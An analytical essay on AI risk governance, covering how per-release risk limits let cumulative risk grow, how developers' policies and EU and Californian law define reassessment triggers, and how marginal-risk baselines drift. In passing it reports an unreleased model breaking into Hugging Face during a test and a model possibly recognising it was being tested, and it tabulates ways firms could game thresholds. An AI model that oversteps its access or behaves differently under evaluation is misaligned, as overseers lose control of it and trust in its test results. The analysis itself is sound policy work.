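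AI models are close substitutes, so the error could be large. Suppose three companies each offer a model for office work. Compared with a world without AI, each model is worth $10 billion a year and causes $4 billion of expected harm, so each passes. But because the models do much the same work, all three together are worth only $11 billion. If their harms add, the total expected harm is $12 billion, and the three releases fail as a group.

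Hoehn and Randall describe two sound methods. An analyst can value all the parts at once, or value them in sequence and count for each part only what it adds to those before it. With the second method, the first model passes with a benefit of $10 billion, while the second and third together add $1 billion and fail. The result depends on the order, which would give companies another reason to release first.

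The harms in this example may also overlap. If the same criminals would use any of the three models, the total harm is still $4 billion and the group passes easily. The reply therefore fails only when benefits overlap more than harms do. That is plausible for accidents and loss of control, where the models' risks add up even though they all serve the same customers. An assessor must also measure benefits and harms against the same baseline. Comparing benefits with a world without AI and harms with a world full of rival models would let almost anything pass.

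Harms can also interact. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask which catastrophes a society should pay to prevent when it faces several. The ordinary test, approving any project whose benefit exceeds its cost, works for a few small projects but fails when projects are large relative to the economy, or "small but large in number". In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date, and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Each project passes the test on its own, because people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of the catastrophes. Yet people are better off preventing only one than preventing both, since paying twice leaves them only 42% of their consumption.

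AI releases reverse this problem because they bring benefits and add risks. Under the same assumptions, suppose that each of two releases raises consumption by 55%, now and later, but also causes a catastrophe that halves later consumption. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, where higher is better, welfare is −2 with neither release. Either release alone raises it to −1.94, so each is acceptable on its own. Both together lower it to −2.08, because the second catastrophe strikes people who are already poor, and each further loss hurts them more.

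The effect is strong here because the catastrophes are certain. If each had an independent probability of 0.01%, both would happen only once in 100 million cases, and adding the probabilities would be nearly right. Interaction matters when the total risk is already large, or when a shared cause, such as a flaw common to many models, could produce several catastrophes together.

The reply also leaves out who gains and who loses. Cost-benefit analysis, as Hoehn and Randall explain, tests whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. It doesn't require them to pay, and when they don't, weighing one group's gains against another's losses takes an ethical judgement. With ordinary projects, one can hope that most people will win more often than they lose over the years. Catastrophe risk from AI may never even out in this way, and people killed in a catastrophe can't be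 compensated. A farmer who neither uses AI products nor benefits from them indirectly gains nothing from any release but bears part of the risk from every one, so each further release leaves him worse off.

Risk limits can protect such people directly. Koessler and colleagues note that limits mostly reflect the principle of utility, which seeks the greatest overall benefit, but can reflect other principles. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit on the total risk to people who gain nothing from AI would also protect them directly, but a per-release limit cannot, because it does not restrict how often they are exposed.

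Even where the reply is sound in principle, it depends on figures nobody has. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty. A company applying this analysis to its own releases could use sales data to estimate the benefits but could do little more than guess at the harm.

### What a clean record shows

Forty releases without a catastrophe would not show that the risk per release is below a limit of 0.01%, so a developer could not use such a record to answer the splitting argument. If every release carries the same independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of that record is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls below 5% when p is above 7.2%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore shows only that the risk per release is below about 7%, which is roughly 700 times the limit. If the risk were 7.2%, the next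 40 releases would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

| True risk per release | Multiple of a 0.01% limit | Chance that 40 releases pass without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 67% |
| 7.2% | 720 | 5% |

An industry whose risk was 100 times the limit would still have a clean record two times out of three, so a clean record is weak evidence of compliance. When no catastrophe has occurred, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is approximately three divided by the number of releases. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 500 years at 60 releases a year.

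Other statistical methods give a lower figure, but not a useful one. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 40 clean releases, it puts the risk from the next one at 1 in 42, or 2.4%. Someone who had good reason before the first release to think the risk was below 0.01% can still think so, but the 40 clean releases add almost no support for that belief.

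Assuming equal risks also makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Newer models are more capable, so the early releases may be weak evidence about the next one. If only the last five resemble it, the upper bound rises from 7% to 45%. Some releases may also be too recent for their harm to have appeared, since a weapons project can take years. The record is stronger evidence against a flaw that all the models share, as in the earlier example.

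Failed attacks and breaches of safeguards are better evidence of the risk than the absence of catastrophe, since they happen often enough for assessors to count them. An assessor who knows how often attackers complete the first few steps of a plan can estimate how often they would complete all of them.

### Lowering the figure without lowering the risk

A company can reduce its reported figure without reducing the danger, whatever the unit of assessment. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the thresholds or definitions in AI classification schemes to lighten their regulatory burden. A numeric limit would encourage the same behaviour. The table below assumes a limit of 0.01%, and all the figures are invented.

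| Unit | Way to lower the figure | Actual risk | Figure that the company or industry compares with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Issue one upgrade as four smaller updates | 0.03% | 0.0075%, four times |
| Model's lifetime | Replace the model every six months with a near copy, instead of running it for two years | 0.02% | 0.005%, four times |
| Release or company-year | Count only harm within 12 months, when the likeliest attack would take three years to prepare | 0.02% | Close to 0 |
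| Company-year | Leave out misuse that a competitor's model would also have made possible | 0.04% | 0.008% |
| Industry-year | Leave out small developers and the copies of published models that other people run | 0.015% | 0.009% |

None of these moves requires a false estimate, so an auditor who checked each number would find nothing wrong. The fourth is particularly hard to address because of the gap in the but-for test. If every company makes that move at the same time, no company's figure includes the misuse they have in common.

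Broader units are harder to game. Splitting a release or retiring a model early does not change a company-year figure, which includes all the parts, and blaming a competitor does not change an industry-year figure. Shortening the time window can lower the figure for any unit, unless the assessor attributes harm to the activity that caused it. Environmental law has dealt with the splitting of projects, called segmentation, for decades.

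Intentions are hard to judge because each of these moves can have an innocent purpose. A developer may release a model in stages to find problems early, or replace a model after six months because the new one is safer. The table shows moves that a numeric limit would give developers a reason to make, but no such limit appears to apply to AI companies, so they haven't had much reason to make them for that purpose so far.

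Reviews can create the opposite incentive, to combine many changes into one large release. If every release needs a full set of tests, outside evaluators and a board decision, bundling saves the company time and money. Twelve small updates that each need six weeks of review would take 72 weeks if reviewed one after another, while a single annual upgrade might take ten weeks. Bundling also lets reviewers see how the changes work together. But each step is larger, the company learns less between steps, and a safety fix may have to wait months for the next release.

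Under a per-release limit, a company whose models are far below the limit has no need to split an upgrade into smaller releases and will bundle updates to save on reviews. A company close to the limit may find that four small updates pass where one large upgrade would fail, and it will pay for the extra reviews. Splitting should therefore be most common among the companies with the riskiest models.

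### Per-century risk and cumulative risk in ethics

Philosophers have debated the same issue for risk that accumulates over centuries rather than releases. Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do, mainly because so many people could live in it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to how some of them calculate the value of preventing human extinction. He separates period risk, the chance of extinction in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance that it happens at least once over many centuries. The formula for independent risks connects the two.

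His main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 100 million lives. This holds only if the 10⁻⁸ is a reduction in cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, the risk must average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million.) Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%. The apparently tiny reduction would therefore require an average risk per century about 100,000 times lower than their estimate for this one.

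Thorstad counts the use of cumulative risk as a mistake, but his reasons don't support per-model accounting. He first objects that a number that looks small in one unit can amount to a huge demand in another. The same objection applies to a small per-release limit that permits a large total. He also objects that people today can lower the risk in nearby centuries but have little influence on the risk a million centuries from now. This reasoning implies that decision-makers should answer for whatever they can control. An AI company controls all of its own releases this year, so it should answer for more than one release at a time, though not for the whole industry or for models that others will build in 2060.

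He also treats long-term safety as a problem of coordination between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, then 100,000 later generations would have to reduce their risk to zero to compensate. Releases are similar, since one model with a risk of 1% uses up as much of a cumulative risk budget as 100 models at 0.01%. But generations have a harder task than companies, because no generation can inspect or punish later ones, while a regulator can supervise a company through its whole series of models.

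The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk, the danger from everything other than the risk being reduced. He recalculates an estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. In one version of the original estimate, the programme costs $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a 20% chance of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000, because something else would probably destroy the future the programme had saved.

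Martin and Pindyck find the reverse. In their example, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only threat, and 40% if there were also a second. The results differ because Martin and Pindyck model disasters that people survive, not extinction. Survivors are left poorer, so each further loss matters more to them, provided they are fairly averse to risk. Extinction can happen only once, so preventing one cause of it is worth less when there are others. For the kind of disaster that American state laws describe, with more than 50 people killed or badly injured, risk from other developers would thus be a reason for each company to take more care. For extinction, that risk weakens the case for restraint by one company acting alone.

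The strongest reply to Thorstad disputes his assumption that the risk stays constant. In the blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that humanity might reach a state in which the risk is close to zero, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. If there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible and a 10% chance of surviving until then, the value of preventing extinction now falls by a factor of 100, which is small compared with the number of future people at stake. A reader commenting on the post objects that this reply makes the case for reducing risk now depend on a dangerous technology also being able to remove all the other dangers.

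Both sides accept the underlying mathematics. A constant risk per century, however small, makes extinction certain eventually, but a risk that falls fast enough does not. If the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after, humanity has about a 65% chance of never going extinct. The same holds for AI releases. With a constant limit of 0.01% per release, the total has no ceiling, while a limit that halved with each release would keep the total below 0.02%. A developer could not keep halving its risk for long, but the example shows that the splitting argument depends heavily on its first premise, that every release faces the same limit. As long as releases continue, a per-release limit bounds the total only if it keeps falling fast enough.

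## What counts as a new model in company policies and law

To apply a limit to each model, a company must first decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers frequently change their models by training them further, connecting them to new tools, or letting them work longer on each task. Fully assessing every change would take more effort than most changes deserve, so the company needs a reassessment trigger, a rule that specifies which changes require a new assessment.

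Whether a new version triggers a reassessment depends mostly on what the company compares it with. Suppose each release is 1.5 times as capable as the one before, on some suitable measure, and the company reassesses when a model is four times as capable as its reference point. If the reference point is always the previous release, the company never reassesses, even though its twelfth new release is about 130 times as capable as the original model. If the reference point is the last model the company assessed, the fourth new release is about 5.1 times as capable as that model and triggers an assessment. A company can also use a fixed level of ability as its trigger, in which case it doesn't matter how many releases it took to reach that level.

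All of these rules concern models' capabilities, so a company could reassess at exactly the right times and still leave out the risk from every model it has in service except the newest.

### Anthropic's move from a formula to a judgement

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. The company ran a new comprehensive assessment if the model was "notably more capable", meaning that its effective compute had risen at least fourfold or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute expresses a performance gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced it, so better algorithms count as well as larger training runs. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy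 asked for it.

Small changes added up under this rule because the reference point stayed fixed until the next assessment. The six-month condition would usually have been met first. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute, and if that takes a year, a fourfold rise takes between seven and eight months.

The interval was once three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work after one round of tests finished three days late in 2024. The longer interval gave testers more time but let models change more between assessments. If effective compute rises ninefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. Anthropic partly allowed for this growth by asking testers to forecast how much better a model would perform by the next round. It could also permit less than a fourfold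 increase when a model was just below a capability threshold.

Anthropic dropped the formula when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. If a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly".

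The new reference point moves more easily than the old one because an analysis in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and tests, is enough to move it. Suppose "significantly" meant ten points on an index of ability, and Anthropic released a model each month that scored three points higher than the last. If every system card analysed the relevant risks, each model would be only three points above the last one analysed, and no release would trigger a separate analysis. If only the periodic reports moved the reference point, the fourth release would trigger one, at 12 points above the last model a report covered.

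In this example, Anthropic has publicly analysed every model, and it would have to cover every publicly deployed model in its next periodic report, at most six months later. The weakness is that between reports, nobody has to consider how much the whole series has changed. The policy also lets Anthropic analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, which saves work and could reveal risks that the models share.

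The old formula had faults too. Anthropic described effective compute as a fairly new concept and its measurement as an open research question. A fourfold increase may also matter much more just below a dangerous level than far below it. A judgement can take such differences into account, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a number.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the associated risks. Examples include every frontier model intended for outside users, and agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only employees use them. A major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, also counts if it makes the earlier reports inapplicable. An incremental update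 counts if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

The word "unexpectedly" weakens the clause on updates, since ten small improvements could each be as large as planned. The framework's main test partly makes up for this because it uses fixed thresholds. If the tenth update reaches a threshold, OpenAI has to assess it, even if each update was small.

The fixed levels are far apart, however. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes only two, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open unprecedented ones. A company might release many models between the two, all under much the same safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new launch. Readers would then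 have to add up the risks across models themselves.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Under this framework, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It decides on one model at a time, using experience with other deployed models as evidence about the new one but not adding their risk to its total. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. This record could serve as a trigger for reopening the decision if a later change brings about one of those conditions.

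The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused some training and research until the work could meet stricter standards. Because the model was unreleased, a rule that applies only from release would have missed this danger.

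OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review at each of three stages: research in sealed-off computer environments, use by employees, and use by outsiders. A model now gets a new review whenever more people gain access to it, even if the model has not changed. Reviewers assess whether the protections are sufficient for that model's abilities and access, so the unit of assessment is one model at one stage.

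Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The rule does not specify which earlier version to use for the comparison. If the company compares each version with the one before, a series of small gains may never trigger a new assessment. Comparing each version with the last one assessed would eventually catch them.

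### The unit in European and American law

European law sets duties for each model and defines a model broadly. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a model begins with its main pre-training run, the large first stage of training, and includes any changes the developer makes afterwards. A company that updates a model ten times therefore still has one model, and its duties cover the combined result of all ten updates. A new pre-training run starts a new model.

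The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets them do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant tests, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The reference model must generally have been through the full assessment. This limits drift, because a long series of negligible increases in risk could add up to a large one if each less-tested model could serve as the reference for the next.

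Signatories must also decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable, and whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models. The overall judgement considers all of one model's systemic risks together, so a developer can't pass a model merely because its biological and cyber risks are each tolerable. It doesn't cover the developer's other models, so the company in the earlier worked example, with nine models in service, would make nine overall judgements and could pass all nine.

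A different rule applies when another firm modifies a model. The Commission's guidelines treat that firm as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Three firms that build on one another's work, each using 0.8 × 10^25, would together add 80% of the original computation without any of them crossing the threshold. If a single firm did all three rounds, whether it crossed the threshold would depend on whether the Commission treated them as one modification. Computation is also a poor measure of danger here, since a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

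California's SB 53 adds up computation but not risk. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would come under the law after four rounds of fine-tuning that used 10^25 each. The developer of a covered model must publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The statute doesn't define "substantially", so a developer could reasonably treat each of many small changes as too minor to report.

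SB 53 also applies its threshold of more than 50 deaths to each incident separately, as OpenAI notes. If criminals used a model in 30 separate attacks that each killed two people, the 60 deaths wouldn't be a catastrophe under the law. This is a reasonable way to separate catastrophes from ordinary crime, but it means a developer can't count many small harms as one large one.

One duty in SB 53 comes closer to cumulative accounting because it recurs on a schedule and covers a developer's frontier models rather than a single model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. But a company could comply by assessing each model separately, because the law doesn't require a combined figure. New York's RAISE Act, which Anterola and colleagues describe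 alongside SB 53, also gives no method for combining the risk of several models.

| Rule | Unit | What the new version is compared with | Do small successive changes add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Model | Last comprehensively assessed model | Yes, in ability, until the next assessment |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy, between reports | Model | All models with a public risk analysis | Only those since the last public analysis |
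| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deployment | Fixed capability levels and existing reports | Yes, in ability, up to the next level |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Model | Fixed risk tiers | Yes, in ability, up to the next tier |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Model version | Not specified | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | Model, including its later versions | Fully assessed reference model | Yes, within one model |
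| Commission's test for modified models | Modification by another firm | Computation used to train the original | Not across firms |
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Existing model | Computation does, risk doesn't |

None of these rules requires a company to add the risk of a new model to the risk of its older models and compare the total with a limit.

### The test that faster releases could never fail

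*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how a rule can fail when releases speed up. Anterola and colleagues wanted a test for whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development. OpenAI's threshold is a full generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, and Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

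The proposed common threshold is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If progress normally brings r points a year, doubling the rate for a year gives r extra points. Five times the rate for three months gives (5 − 1) × r × 3/12, which is also r. The two companies' thresholds therefore equal the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three and both companies use the same baseline.

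Anterola and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. For each new frontier model from a company, they calculate

rate = (new score − previous model's score) / (new date − previous model's date)

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. In the example, the baseline is the progress from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. The minimum gap prevents false alarms from models released close together. A model that came out two weeks after its predecessor and scored four points higher would show a rate of 104 points a year, more than six times the baseline, though four points is only about three months' normal progress.

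The minimum gap also makes the test useless for a company that releases often. If a company releases a frontier model every month, consecutive models are always one month apart, so the second condition is never met, however fast the models improve. Anterola and colleagues solve this by comparing the new model with the one k releases earlier, where k is large enough to make the gap at least three months.

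| Newest model compared with | Gap | Gain | Rate per year | Multiple of baseline | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 1 month | 7 points | 84 points | 5.1 | No, the gap is too short |
| Two releases back | 2 months | 14 points | 84 points | 5.1 | No, the gap is too short |
| Three releases back | 3 months | 21 points | 84 points | 5.1 | Yes |

The company's progress is the same in all three rows. If the rate of progress is constant or rising, the smallest k that gives a three-month gap is enough, because a longer comparison can't show a higher rate. With monthly releases, the three-month comparison is enough even when progress slows, if the company tests every model, because progress that averages five times the baseline over six months must have averaged at least that rate in one of the two three-month halves.

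Anthropic's releases are already close enough together for this to matter. Anterola and colleagues date Claude Opus 4.5 to 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview to 7 April. Opus 4.7 also has a system card from April, which makes at least four releases in little more than five months. The first three came 73 and 61 days apart, so under the simple version of the test, neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview could have crossed the threshold, whatever its score.

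Anterola and colleagues therefore compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, two releases earlier. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline. A comparison with Opus 4.6, ignoring the minimum gap, gives 3.3 times the baseline. Mythos Preview doesn't cross the threshold in either comparison. The figures are approximate because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart in Anthropic's system card.

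The test still misses slower acceleration. Progress at four times the baseline would never cross the threshold, even if it lasted two years and brought eight years' worth of normal progress. The two companies' thresholds are equivalent when measured by extra progress above trend. By that measure, Anthropic had gained about ten points in those 134 days, some 60% of the 16.4 that a year at double speed would bring. If progress had continued at that pace, it would have reached 16.4 points in about seven months without coming near five times the baseline. A test that added up the extra points over time would catch this.

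The baseline has to stay fixed for a similar reason. Suppose yearly progress doubles, from 16 points to 32, 64 and 128. A company that compared each year with the one before would always find that progress had doubled, but progress in the fourth year is eight times as fast as in the first. Anterola and colleagues therefore fit the trend to a set period, such as 2018 to 2024.

A company could also avoid the threshold by waiting. If it held back the model in the bottom row of the table for a month, the same 21 points would be spread over four months and the rate would fall to 3.9 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, and they suggest outside auditors may have to establish it. They also point out that the test is backward-looking, since a model can speed up research only after it exists.

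This test adds up gains in ability rather than estimating the probability of harm, but the same comparison would work for risk. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment when a company's total annual risk rises by 0.005 percentage points, and each monthly release adds 0.002. No release would trigger an assessment if compared only with the month before, but the third would if compared with the company's risk before the first release, because the total rise would be 0.006 points.

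For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed level instead. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards after a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once, using no more than 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered no cyber safeguards under that policy, though it performed better on the test than GPT-5.5.

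Splitting an upgrade into small releases doesn't help a company when the rule sets a fixed level, and it may hurt. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test and so appearing to be below the level. If the company released four such models and tested each ten times, the chance that all four would appear to be below it would fall to 13%. Zero successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that a model is below the level, just as a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low.

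Biological tests are harder to use in this way. Anthropic ran trials that measured how much its models improved people's work on laboratory protocols, and it treated a doubling as a warning sign. People using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without AI, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the drop could be noise, or could have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested. Several successive models can therefore score just under a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether one of them has crossed it.

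### When the trigger itself changes

The texts of these policies also change in small steps. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks (43 files) and any explanations the developers published for their revisions. He traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and marked a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, trigger or consequences. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

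Developers' explanations did not identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% when an explanation only had to mention the commitment or its general class. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left 70% of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same version label or web address.

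These figures warrant some caution. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the scheme and held the hypothesis being tested, settled the doubtful cases alone. His corrections mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient figure and left the strict one nearly unchanged. The strict standard is also hard to meet because a brief explanation of a long document can't mention everything.

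Anthropic does better than most on this measure. It publishes a redline showing every change in wording with its minor revisions. For version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the fourfold trigger, Anthropic lists no redline, and the policy's changelog refers readers to a separate post for a summary. A list of the old commitments and what became of each would have been easier to follow than a redline of a complete rewrite, which would have been nearly unreadable.

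Current law doesn't require developers to list the changes they make to their frameworks. Zhu explains that signatories of the EU code must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office, and that California gives developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. But a company can justify its revision without identifying every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes that the law also require a list of changes, which would let a regulator compare five revisions and see how far a trigger had moved. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a regulator who read only the latest justification would have missed the larger change across those versions.

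## Measuring added risk against a baseline that moves

The rules in the previous section mostly compare a new model's abilities with those of an older one, but companies also compare risks. Marginal risk is the risk that a model or company adds compared with a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. If the yearly chance of a large biological attack is 1.10% without a new model and 1.12% with it, the model's marginal risk is 0.02 percentage points. That figure depends on what the assessor includes in the world without the model.

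### Possible baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines for frontier AI: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reduces these to two types: a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available.

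The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. The new model brings the yearly chance of an attack to 1.12% in every row.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack in the baseline | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| World before modern AI | 1.00% | 0.12 points |
| World with only the models of 2023 | 1.02% | 0.10 points |
| Today's world without any of the company's models | 1.07% | 0.05 points |
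| Today's world, including the company's previous model | 1.10% | 0.02 points |

Under a limit of 0.03 points, the model passes only if the baseline includes everything already on the market. The row that removes all of the company's models measures the risk added by the company as a whole, so it is a form of cumulative accounting.

Koessler and colleagues think a limit should usually apply to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But they are unsure whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether the company's own systems count or only its competitors'. They also want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

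Murray and colleagues note that their first step, estimating the risk without language models, applies differently to loss of control, which cannot happen without AI. Measured against a world without AI, the marginal risk of losing control therefore equals the absolute risk. It can look smaller only if the baseline already includes AI.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which type of baseline they use. Two companies could therefore both report a "small" marginal risk when one means 0.12 points and the other 0.02. Advice to regulators has the same problem. In the University of California, Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing models with "appropriate base cases" to tell "minimal" increases in risk from "substantial" ones.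 The model in the table could fit either label, depending on the base case.

### How small increases compound

Suppose a company's model carries an annual risk of 0.01%, and a rule lets each release carry up to 10% more risk than its predecessor. If the company uses the full allowance every time, the first ten releases all pass, and the tenth carries about 2.6 times the original risk (1.1¹⁰). If the 10% limit were measured from the original model instead, the second release would fail, at 21% above the baseline. Even a limit of 50% above the original would stop the fifth release, unless the company added safeguards to bring the risk back down.

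The increases compound because the allowance is a percentage of a growing baseline. After 50 releases the risk would be 117 times the original, or about 1.2% a year. If the rule instead allowed 0.001 percentage points per release, the risk after 50 releases would be 0.06%. Stating increases in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues advise, greatly slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

Splitting an upgrade into smaller releases helps a company under this rule too. An upgrade that raises risk by 60% fails as a single release but passes as five that each add about 9.9%. A yearly allowance would remove this advantage, though the risk would still reach 2.6 times the original after ten years.

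Risk grows faster when companies compare their new models with competitors' models instead of only with their own. Suppose five companies take turns releasing models, six each per year, and each new model carries 10% more risk than the riskiest one on the market. After a year and 30 releases, the riskiest model would be about 17 times as risky as the riskiest one at the start. If a company compared its models only with its own previous ones, the increase would be to about 1.8 times. Each company's new model would also be 61% riskier than the one it replaced, so it would exceed a 10% limit measured against the company's own previous model while meeting the same limit measured against the market.

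Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which several companies each accept a small increase and nobody notices the total. Both papers argue that this could happen, but neither measures how much risk has built up this way.

Developers who publish their models' weights face the same problem with less chance to correct it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, gives the same warning about successive releases and recommends that developers periodically review whether the trend calls for a different threshold. The post-AI baseline can fall when a company retires a dangerous model from its own servers, but published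 weights stay in the baseline permanently, so every later model seems to add less risk.

A company can use a moving baseline and still keep track of the total risk. If the company in the first example recorded each increase in percentage points and added them up, the ten increases would come to 0.016 points, the full rise from 0.01% to 0.026%. The rise goes unnoticed only because the company doesn't count increases it has already approved. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last of these requires someone to keep a running total.

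### The case for marginal risk

The best argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. Suppose other developers have already raised the chance of an attack from 1.00% to 1.10%, and a company has a model that would help defenders enough to lower it to 1.09%. That is still 0.09 percentage points above the level before AI, so a rule with a fixed pre-AI baseline and a 0.03-point limit would block a release that reduces risk. A baseline that includes the effect of other developers' models correctly measures the release as a 0.01-point reduction.

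The argument also applies when attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model. Holding back a second model then protects almost nobody, and the public loses whatever good it would have done. Holding it back could even do harm if the company's customers moved to a competitor with weaker safeguards, because more people would then use the more dangerous model.

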